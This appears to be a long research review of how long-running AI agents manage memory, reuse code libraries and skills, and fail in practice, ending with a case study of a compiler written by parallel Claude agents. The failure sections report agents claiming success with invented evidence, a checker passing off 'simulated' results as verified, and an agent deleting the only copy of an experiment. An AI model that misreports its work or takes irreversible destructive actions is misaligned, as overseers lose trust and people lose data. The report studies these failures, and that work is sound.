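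There is some evidence that a long history distracts agents. Hsu and colleagues suggest running each task once with the full history and once with the notes. If a task succeeds only with the full history, the notes have lost something, and if it succeeds only with the notes, the history was distracting the agent. They found both kinds of case. On questions about long conversations, their system beat methods with no limit on context while using at most 16% as many tokens, which agrees with Chroma's finding that models answer such questions better from the relevant parts alone. On LOCA-Bench, an existing compression method also beat full history with all three models, by 1 to 6 points. But GPT-5.5 with a complete log did about equally well with a large window and a small one, so distraction can't have been its main problem.

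The length of a compressed history is a poor guide to its usefulness. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which records to keep. One chose records that covered the history's content as widely as possible, while the other first protected goals, recent steps, errors and changes to files. When both kept the same number of records, the first method retained 31% of the records most similar to the agent's next action and the second retained 69%. Similarity is only a rough sign of what the agent will need, and in real tasks the second method saved 21% of tokens but did not clearly improve results.

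Changing how the agent represents or divides the work, as in the comparison of pairs and the belief states, produced the largest gains that extra room can't explain. These gains are the best support so far for the abstraction hypothesis. However, the successful systems also used more model calls, ran code or checked their own work, so none of them shows the effect of abstraction alone. Ordinary summaries rarely beat the full record, but this is weak evidence that a better representation wouldn't help, because models often write those summaries from poor instructions.

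### Training a model to manage its history

Training improves this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model working recursively. Its scores on their four kinds of question rose by a median of 28%, though the training tasks were unrelated to them. They also trained an even smaller model on texts of 64,000 tokens, and it improved on texts of a million tokens. This suggests that part of the skill doesn't depend on length, which fits the horizon generalisation that Kim and colleagues found.

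Current scores with small windows are therefore a poor guide to what is possible, and the effect of better instructions on Kimi also supports this. Training makes the window less of a limit, but it can't compress facts that have no shorter form.

Good summaries of long jobs are also hard to reward, because a failure at the end doesn't show whether the summary caused it. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by checking what the agent did soon after each compaction. But if a summary at step 130 left out the failed tax fix and the agent didn't try it again until step 250, a check covering only the next few actions would miss the mistake.

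## Experiments on whether models form and reuse abstractions

Experiments on abstraction have to follow a model from one task to the next, because the value of an abstraction is only clear when an agent reuses it. A summary of the invoicing repair shortens the record of that one job, while a tested function for rounding amounts also shortens every later job that involves rounding.

### From a repeated fragment to a named function

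Programmers who keep writing the same code usually turn it into a function. Library learning automates this. Suppose the invoicing program rounds amounts in 40 places, each with its own 30-token copy of the code, or 1,200 tokens in all. A shared function takes 40 tokens to define and 6 tokens to call, so the definition and 40 calls come to 280 tokens, a saving of 77%. In general, replacing n copies saves

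n × (f − k) − d

tokens, where f is the length of the fragment, k the length of a call and d the length of the definition. Here the function pays for itself from the second use. If the program rounded in only one place, the function would lengthen the code from 30 tokens to 46. The count leaves out another benefit, which is that a programmer who finds a wrong assumption about rounding can correct it in one place instead of 40.

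*LILO* (2023) describes a system that builds a library of functions over repeated rounds. In each round, a language model solves a batch of tasks, and a compression algorithm finds fragments that the solutions share and makes them into functions. The system then rewrites the solutions to use these functions, has the language model document each function, and starts the next round with the new library.

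Counting tokens rewards cryptic code. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, therefore measured length in bits, using the probability p that a language model gives to the text. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten, so clear, conventional code is cheap and strange abbreviations are expensive. The aim is to find the library L and the rewritten programs r that minimise

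−log p(L) + Σ −log p(r | L)

provided that every program still passes at least as many tests as before.

The Librarian system takes similar programs three at a time, has a model propose eight ways to rewrite them around shared functions, and keeps the shortest version that passes the tests. On sets of 30 solutions to programming contest problems, it cut the solutions' description length by 47%. The programs called each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once.

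Ordinary coding agents did much worse at this in 2025. When Kovačič and colleagues asked agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini to merge whole projects around a shared library, the description got longer in all 12 collections they list, by 20% to about 800%. Sometimes an agent wrote a library, imported it, and then wrote the same code again without calling it. Those models are old, but it is worth checking whether newer ones also write what look like abstractions and get no use out of them.

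### Libraries that nobody reused

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reports the best-known negative result, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The paper examined two systems whose developers had credited the systems' success at mathematics to growing libraries. One of them, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a computer can check and saves lemmas, small results that might help with other proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had saved, only 1,233 reached the final step of a successful proof, and one appeared word for word in two solutions. The other system, TroVE, saves Python functions. In a rerun on 3,201 questions, it successfully reused a function three times.

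Removing the libraries did little harm. When the researchers stopped LEGO-Prover from sharing anything between problems, it solved one fewer of the 12 problems. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested. The researchers concluded that the systems gained mainly from making several attempts and correcting their own mistakes, though they suspected that TroVE's test questions were too varied for much reuse.

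In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers tested LEGO-Prover again with newer models, and this time found no lemma that the system had reused word for word. With 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4o solved 29% of a sample of problems using LEGO-Prover and 23% using a simpler method with no library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and with equal spending the scores were 24% and 23%.

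Extra attempts can look like learning. *Hippo* (2026) reports that a web-browsing agent with no memory succeeded in 64% of single attempts, but solved 74% of tasks at least once when given eight attempts. A system that saves its experience should therefore have to outperform an agent that simply tries again. Some newer systems seem to meet this standard. For example, *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) reports an advantage over other methods on competition mathematics and programming at every amount of compute tested.

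### Newer models reuse their own code

The clearest evidence of reuse comes from robotics. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models write Python programs that control a robot, mostly in simulation. After each task, the agent saves useful routines and notes in a library that its programs for later tasks can import. *SEAR* compared these agents with agents that started every task with an empty library, and graded the finished programs on starting positions the agents had never seen.

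Three runs of Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different routines a total of 660 times during the first half of RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks. About half of the model's RoboLab programs used routines it had written for a different simulator. One routine, for gripping a bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs. This is far more reuse than Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found. Kimi K3 also carried many routines over to the new simulator, but the other three models carried over almost none.

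The library helped most when a model had a moderate success rate without it. It added about 12 percentage points for models that succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time on their own, but only 3 points for weaker models, which saved little that was worth using, and 1 point for stronger models, which had little room to improve.

The most useful comparison is between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on RoboLab, which were 47% with no library, 42% with its own, 61% with Opus's and 56% with Kimi's. Opus's library may have helped because Opus is better at these tasks, but that doesn't explain the gain from Kimi's, since Kimi scored only 30% without a library. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently use good abstractions but had not written them. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, while Kimi's had general routines for controlling the gripper.

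This is close to the experiment proposed at the start, in which researchers give an agent ready-made abstractions. The gain of 14 points over no library supports the abstraction hypothesis, since the model stayed the same. But the libraries also contained facts about what works on these robots, so some of the gain may come from those facts rather than the abstractions.

General routines also explain much of what carried over to unfamiliar scenes. Wang and colleagues had Opus write one program for many tasks before it knew what the tasks were. In scenes it had never explored, the program succeeded 52% of the time on tasks that needed only routines that already worked elsewhere, and 1% of the time on tasks that needed a routine that had never worked.

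Libraries also preserve mistakes. A faulty routine in a library can do more harm than a false sentence in a summary, because it can spoil every job that uses it rather than just one. In one run, Opus wrote a routine to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly, and tested it on only 16 attempts. The routine then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved as a fact that the routine was reliable, so later sessions relied on it too, and the run scored 4.6%. Two runs with the same set-up but without that routine scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

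Written lessons have proved less reliable than code. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested two methods that save workflows or lessons from past web-browsing tasks. When the tasks came in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, the better method raised the average score by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower than an agent with no memory. Many of the saved lessons were plausible but useless, such as advice to call a website's programming interface when the agent could only use a browser. Better information about the tasks and the environment recovered about a third of the loss.

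The agents in this study used GPT-5 mini, a fairly weak model, so stronger models might write better lessons. Still, the effect of task order is a reason to be cautious about agents that learn on the job, since real work rarely starts with the easy cases.

### Skills written by people and by models

Developers now package this kind of knowledge as skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or reference material. The harness gives the model a short description of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when they seem relevant.

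Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and software. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 34% to 51%, and every combination improved. For three of them, the researchers also asked the model to write its own skills. One session wrote the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then tried the task with only those skills. The success rates, in percent, were:

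| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43 | 35 | 61 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 47 | 36 | 67 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 25 | 61 |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues read a small sample of runs to find out why. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs they read, the agent never opened the skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but unopened skills shouldn't lower the score by 11 points, so part of the loss remains unexplained. For Claude Code, both sessions shared one workspace, and writing the skills sometimes took effort away from the task. When agents did open a skill, they tended to trust it even where it was wrong.

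In one case where a model's own skill clearly beat the one written by people, the model had inspected the task's files and written down almost exactly what to change, so the skill would have been useless for any other task.

These results provide little evidence about whether models can learn from experience, because the models had to write the skills before doing the task. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *SkillLearnBench*. They had models write a skill from one example of a task, in some cases after trying it, and then tested the skill on several variants with different data. A fixed agent completed 10% of the variants with no skill and 74.5% with skills written by people. The best skill-generation method closed about 45% of that gap, raising the agent's completion rate to roughly 39%.

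So models can write skills that carry over to new cases, though these are much worse than the ones people write. The two benchmarks gave different results on whether a model's own skills are better than none, probably in part because Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill, so a bad skill could do little harm. In their experiments, skills improved over several rounds when a teacher who could see the human-written skill answered the model's questions, but not when the model only reviewed its own work. Opus's faulty checking routine shows how self-review can go wrong.

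Many of the human-written skills supplied missing expertise, so the gain from them can't be credited entirely to good abstractions. On a task about flood risk, success rose from 2% to 69% when the skill named the standard statistical method that American hydrologists use. An agent that doesn't know which method to use can fail this task even if it is good at abstraction. Consistent with this, skills added 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, where models already know most standard procedures. The benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about long programming jobs, which supply most of the data on time horizons.

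Memory could also have played a part. Li and colleagues report that their agents worked in a sliding window of only 8,000 tokens and lost the oldest turns when it filled up, so a skill that shortened the work would help partly by saving space. The small window might also explain why the longest skills added only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for shorter ones, although only five tasks had such long skills. To separate these effects, researchers would have to repeat the test with a large window and add irrelevant text as long as the skills to the runs without them.

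SkillsBench also gives each agent the right skill for the task, which makes reuse easier than it is in practice. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to compare agents given the right skill with agents that have to find it in a library, both with and without memory of earlier successes. They have published the design and four tasks but no results yet. Comparing results across papers also requires care, because the tasks in SkillsBench have changed between versions (*Evolve Where It Matters*, 2026).

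### Storing experience in weights

Libraries and skills store experience as text or code, which a model has to find and read again. The closest equivalent to human long-term memory would be changing the model's weights, either during a single task (test-time training) or over a series of tasks (continual learning). Experience stored this way takes up no room in the context window. The main danger is that new training overwrites old abilities.

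Wang and colleagues compared robot skills written as code with skills learned in a model's weights. In one mode, Opus collected successful runs of its own control programs and used them to train a separate model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On two sets of household tasks, the trained model scored within two percentage points of the programs. On RoboLab, it scored 47%, while the programs scored 68%.

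The difference seems to come from the number of examples. The trained model succeeded 21% of the time on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful demonstrations, compared with 94% on tasks with at least 300. Some of this gap must be because hard tasks produce fewer successes. But needing many examples would be a serious problem in the invoicing repair, where the agent has to learn from a single failure of the tax fix, which a one-line note can record immediately.

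Code and weights also failed under different conditions. Explicit abstractions, such as these programs, work as long as their assumptions hold but can fail completely otherwise. When the researchers moved the camera, the programs' success rate fell to 9% because the code assumed a fixed camera position, while the trained model still managed 69%. Under the other hardware faults, the programs succeeded 90% of the time.

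In these experiments, Opus trained a different model and never changed its own weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that keeps learning during a long job.

### Abstractions inside a model

A model might also form abstractions in its internal activity without writing them down. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for such abstractions in small networks. They recorded skilled agents visiting coloured locations in a particular order, then trained networks to predict each next action. The agents either moved through a simple grid or were simulated four-legged robots. The training data did not include which location an agent was heading for.

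The networks worked it out anyway. From the activity in the grid network's residual stream, a simple classifier could tell which location the agent was heading for, and it became more certain as the agent moved. To find out whether they could also control this activity, the researchers trained a small adjustment for each destination and applied it halfway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

Here e is the list of numbers in the residual stream and U is a matrix specific to one destination. With one matrix switched on, the network produced all the movements needed to reach that destination. When the researchers switched matrices in the right order, the network completed routes that were longer than any in its training and visited the destinations in new orders.

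They then trained a second network to discover such adjustments without labels and to decide when to switch between them. It learned to hold one adjustment for many steps and change it when the agent reached its destination. These adjustments closely resemble the options described earlier, with a policy and a stopping condition, but nobody had to specify them by hand. When the only reward came at the end of a route, the agent could learn the task by choosing among these adjustments, but not through ordinary reinforcement learning, which varies one action at a time.

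This is good evidence that predicting single steps can teach a network about longer units of behaviour, and that using those units makes long tasks easier to learn. But the researchers built the tasks out of reusable pieces and gave the network skilled behaviour to imitate. We can't tell from this whether a large language model has a similar internal unit for "reproduce the bug", or could form a new one in the middle of a repair.

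### How much a model can do without writing anything down

Researchers can at least measure how much work large models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, estimates 50% time horizons for models that answer with no chain of thought. Its main set of public benchmarks covers mathematics, puzzles, programming and other subjects, and requires answers too short for the model to reason in.

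*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, describes the calculation. Each benchmark counts equally, regardless of how many questions it has. The researchers correct the scores for guessing, so a model that answers multiple-choice questions at random gets zero. They then fit a logistic curve of success against human time, as METR does, and resample the data thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. For GPT-5.5, the estimate was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

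GPT-6 Astra did too well for the method to work properly. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up, and the set contains few long tasks, so the data hardly show where its success rate falls to half. The researchers tried several ways around this on the 31 short-answer benchmarks:

| Benchmarks used | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task |
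| Only those with scores that still vary with difficulty | 9 minutes | Not given |
| All 31 and 10 hypothetical ones | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

The hypothetical benchmarks consist of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and the researchers assumed that Astra would fail them all. When a reader asked what justified this, the reply was that Astra still does badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail much longer ones. That seems reasonable, but the number of added benchmarks is arbitrary and affects the result. With three of them, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimated horizon is 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. Overall, the researchers judge that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

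The horizons for the two models are therefore too uncertain to show how much progress there was between them. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and scored 20 points higher on average across all 37. The score rose from 39% to 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of finding the rule behind visual patterns. Astra got a different instruction, to answer at once without planning, which may have helped a little.

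Models with longer horizons may be handling a larger chunk of work in each step, though the benchmarks don't test this interpretation. Eight hours of human work would take 160 steps of 3 minutes but only 16 steps of 30 minutes, so an agent with larger chunks would have a much shorter record to manage. It would be chunking work much as a chess master does when seeing five pieces as one unit.

Astra may instead do more small steps before it answers. In one test, it followed chains of up to ten lookups, each depending on the last, without making a mistake. The task gives a model no way to treat ten lookups as one familiar unit. The effect of filler text also suggests that Astra does more steps. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the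 model more tokens over which to compute. Filler had much smaller effects on most of the other benchmarks tested.

Another possibility is that Astra has learned more facts and standard problems, and so recalls answers that people have to work out. The time people take would then overstate how much the model works out internally. Astra's uneven results fit this explanation, though they fit others too. Its horizon was about 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle and over two hours on a test of spotting suspicious actions by other agents.

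Researchers could test the chunk interpretation by rewriting the problems with unfamiliar symbols while keeping the number of steps the same. If the model relies on familiar chunks, its horizon should shrink sharply, just as chess masters recall far fewer pieces when the board is shuffled. If it mainly does more computation, most of the gain in horizon should remain.

Whatever the explanation, an agent can't safely do half an hour of human work in each unwritten step, because a 50% horizon means it would get half of those steps wrong. With the hypothetical tasks included, Astra's horizon at 80% reliability is only about a minute and a half.

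## How long-running agents fail in practice

The experiments described so far tried to isolate one cause of failure at a time. In real work, several causes act together, and researchers have to reconstruct them from the record of a failed run. They can often find roughly where a run went wrong, but explaining why is harder.

### What a failure label can tell us

Suppose the agent in the invoicing repair changes the invoice format at step 310. One reader of the record might call this a memory failure, because the agent lost track of the owner's condition. Another might blame planning, because the agent chose a fix that required a new format. A third might blame checking, because the agent never compared a new invoice with an old one. Each label is reasonable and suggests a different remedy.

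*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced each of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 44 of them, an agent had approved work that was wrong. The original errors in those runs included poor decisions, invented facts, misread results and garbled task descriptions, and a checker would have needed different information to catch each kind. A Claude model labelled the runs. In 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time.

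Sometimes something other than an agent's mistake ends a run. In one public collection, 26 of 58 runs ended because the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures, usually the agent that browsed the web.

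### Three attempts to count failures

Three studies from 2026 labelled agent failures on a large scale. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 runs, mostly on Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench (fixing real bugs). Two people marked the first mistake in each run, and an AI judge then sorted all the mistakes into types. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues labelled the error that decided the outcome of each failed run on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues had an AI judge label failures on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks.

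The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 6,967 mistakes | 1,184 failed runs | Over 3,100 runs |
| Agreement (κ) | 0.66 between two AI judges | 0.78 to 0.94 between two people | 0.61 between two people and 0.84 between a person and the judge, on 40 runs |
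| Memory | 1.2% | No separate category, but 14.9% neglected or forgot a stated requirement | Part of a 27.5% group that also includes false assumptions |
| Planning | 24.0% | No separate category | Part of the other 72.5% |
| Execution | 45.1% | 8.8% | Part of the other 72.5% |
| Checking | 2.6% | 3.7% acted before basic checks | No separate category |

The shares differ so much partly because the studies define their categories differently. Rahman and colleagues count an ignored instruction as a planning mistake, failure to use earlier evidence as a reasoning mistake, and a mismanaged context window as a tool problem, so their 1.2% for memory is probably too low. Wang and colleagues' 27.5% overestimates memory failures because it includes false assumptions that may have nothing to do with forgetting.

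The large share for execution is also misleading, because Rahman and colleagues' judge classed only 35% of execution mistakes as new errors and the rest as results of earlier ones. Reasoning and planning together accounted for 46% of first mistakes, and execution for 24%. Developers who worked only on execution, the most common kind of mistake, would mostly be fixing the results of earlier errors.

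Agreement between Zhao and colleagues' two human reviewers may be inflated because both started from the same AI draft. The first two studies both used public Terminal-Bench runs by many of the same 2025 models, so their samples may overlap and they shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

Most of these runs were much shorter than the jobs this report covers. Rahman and colleagues' runs averaged about 30 steps. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7, when the context window was probably far from full. Running out of context is therefore unlikely to have caused most of these failures, but it could still matter in a job that lasts for days.

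Wang and colleagues varied the length of tasks by adding subtasks. They report that success rates fell slowly at first and then collapsed, and that on web tasks the collapse came after very few additions. If every subtask carried the same independent risk of failure, the biggest drop would come at the beginning, so a later collapse suggests that longer tasks bring new problems. They blame the collapse on planning and memory, but the added subtasks may also have been harder. The two models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

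### False beliefs about the state of the work

The most common decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' study, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. In one run, an agent built on GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first sign of trouble came 21 steps later, when it tried to save its work to the project's history. A single command would have revealed the mistake at any point. The vending agents that assumed their deliveries had arrived failed similarly.

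Agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error but don't act on it. In 68 of the 95 team runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, none of their 34 responses fully corrected the mistake. They usually changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the problem came back.

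Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Agents also responded to a warning sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs, where only responses before the point at which agents stopped recovering were counted. This probably exaggerates the difference, because agents had the whole run to respond in successful runs but only the early part in failed ones.

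Feedback from the environment may matter more for recovery than whether an agent notices its mistakes. When agents made a mistake on a SWE-bench task, they overlooked it in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, they usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues think the results differ because failing tests reveal errors that the agent's reasoning misses, and passing tests confirm the repair. Within each benchmark, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't. However, the two benchmarks differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

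In METR's transcripts, Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled most when they lacked clear feedback or had to search for relevant information. They also scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or a resource was limited. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted.

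A separate checker can also help if it is good at finding mistakes. Six leading models each located the first mistake in fewer than a third of failed runs on the two main benchmarks. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their human labels. When Scout chose the best of five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 82% to 90%, higher than when the leading models chose. The gain on SWE-bench was only about 2 points. Scout chose among finished attempts, so these results don't show that it could help an agent recover halfway through a long task.

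The agent's own report is a poor substitute for such a check. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it, usually after the run could no longer be saved. The evidence therefore favours addressing false beliefs with frequent checks against the real state of the work, using tests or a checker trained for the purpose. A larger context window would do little to help an agent that ignores contradicting evidence it already has.

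### Repeated attempts

Repeated actions show the clearest improvement in newer models. Kwa and colleagues labelled 31 failed runs by an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by one built on o1, a reasoning model from the following year. Each run got one label:

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
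| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 12 to 2 is probably too large to be chance. But it doesn't show that o1 had a better memory, because the labels have no category for memory, and an agent may repeat a command even though it remembers that the command failed. o1 also solved more of the easy tasks, so its failures came from a harder set, which may help explain the rise in abandoned tasks.

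Newer agents still repeat themselves when they are stuck. Zhao and colleagues looked at what agents did once a failed run was beyond recovery. In 15% of runs they mostly continued with the same approach, and in 24% they kept repairing the wrong problem. Those two groups accounted for 68% of the steps wasted after that point. We can't use these figures to tell whether repetition has become more common since o1, because they describe what agents did after the decisive error, whereas METR's describe why runs failed.

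Games last long enough to show what happens when an agent's context becomes very large. Google reported that when Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, even though its window could hold a million. This is an uncontrolled observation of one system, but it suggests that the improvement METR saw on shorter tasks may not last as the context grows.

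The same agent's long search for an item missing from its edition of the game had a different cause. Breunig explains that a guard who blocks the way wants tea in the 2004 remake but lemonade in the original, which Gemini was playing. The agent had apparently learned in training what the guard wants in the remake and applied that to the original, so a perfect record of its own moves would not have corrected the mistake.

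A record of failed attempts should help when the agent has forgotten them. The best evidence is that Fox and colleagues' game-playing agents scored higher when given a complete log, even though agents without it could write their own notes. When the agent has misdiagnosed the problem, it needs a reason to reconsider. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair, because successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. But easy mistakes are also quicker to fix, so a strict limit would stop some agents that were about to succeed. Requiring a new diagnosis after several failed repairs seems safer than ending the run.

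### Lost constraints and changed goals

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had instructions never to touch the payments part of a database, but later proposed deleting an index there during a clean-up. They call this catastrophic forgetting, but the instruction was still in the agent's context, so a larger context window can't fix the problem.

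Reminding a checker of the task's requirements helps it detect failing runs, but it still misses most of them. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. Among unrecoverable runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the model identified 3% when given only the task's name and 22% when also given a list of the main requirements. Across all kinds of failure, it identified at most 29% and rarely gave a warning before recovery became impossible.

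It is better to have software test any constraint that it can. The owner of the invoicing program could add a test that compares a newly saved invoice with an old one. That test would fail immediately after step 310, whether or not the condition was still in any model's context. Constraints that software can't test should at least stay in the record word for word, because a summary may omit them.

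Agents can violate constraints that nobody wrote down because they seemed obvious. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Their main AI judge found 65 unsafe actions across all runs, 75% of them irreversible, though a second judge disagreed about how common such actions were. Backups and limited permissions would protect the data even if the agent's judgment didn't improve.

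Goals can also change when one agent hands work to another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 10 of 59 runs by one kind of agent team, the managing agent passed on a garbled or different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question. The paper estimates that setting fixed terms for the task at the start could have caught the error in 67% of all the failed runs it studied, but it did not rerun any of them to test this. Passing on the user's original words is easy and would at least let the other agents notice a discrepancy.

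### A compiler written in two weeks

Failed benchmark runs reveal little about how agents keep a large project going. The best-documented case is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 write one from scratch. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

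Each session began in a fresh workspace with no earlier conversation, so the agent worked out what to do from the code, progress files and test results. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. At about ten tokens a line, the finished code would come to a million tokens, which is a lot to read before every step. The agents wrote about 140 million tokens in total, or 1,400 for every line in the final program, so most of their output went into reasoning, tests and discarded attempts.

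Carlini put most of his effort into tests and feedback. The tests printed only a few lines and sent the details to log files, to avoid filling the context window. They could also run on a sample of 1% or 10% of cases, because Claude has no sense of time and would otherwise spend hours testing.

Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after the task, and the version-control system stopped two agents from claiming the same one. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It failed when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail task. Every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one.

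Carlini solved this with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection, and if it failed, the agent could narrow the selection down. The test let agents work on different files at once. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these required a further search.

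So success depended on memory, mainly memory in files. The tests seem to have mattered most, because each new agent could learn the state of the work from them and, for the kernel, they divided one large problem into smaller ones. The project also gives some support to the abstraction hypothesis, since the same model made progress again once it had a better way to divide the problem. But that idea came from Carlini, not from the agents. Nobody ran the project without the notes or without the tests, so we can't say how much each contributed.

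Compilers are also unusually suited to this method because they have large public test suites, and the agents could get the right answer from GCC whenever they needed it. The owner of the invoicing program has no second program known to be correct to check against.

The model mattered as well. When Carlini tried the project with earlier Claude 4 models, the first ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In their survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues argue that the harness often limits an agent, but they consider it an open question how much of the ability to do long tasks comes from the harness and how much from the model. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. GPT-5, for example, passed 34% of their tasks with one harness and 45% with another.

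Progress on the compiler stalled in two ways. New features and fixes frequently broke parts that had worked, even after Carlini added automatic tests for every change, which suggests that the program had become hard to change safely. Opus 4.6 also failed to write one component that Linux needs to start on some processors. Its version produced over 60 kilobytes of code where Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. This failure looks like a gap in skill. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models may overcome both problems.

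Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language and the LLVM compiler toolkit, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Lattner was generally impressed and argued that design and clear abstraction matter more as AI takes over writing code.

### Code that gets harder to extend

A program can pass its tests and still be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents extend their own programs on 36 problems, split into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives a new requirement and its existing code, but no record of earlier conversations and no access to the tests.

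In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python into every part of the program has to rewrite much of it later, while one that starts with a general way to describe a language can add the others with little extra work.

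Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They calculate a function's complexity as

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. A function is overcomplicated if its CC is above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a CC of 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with a CC of 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. A program made of all eleven would have an erosion score of 50%.

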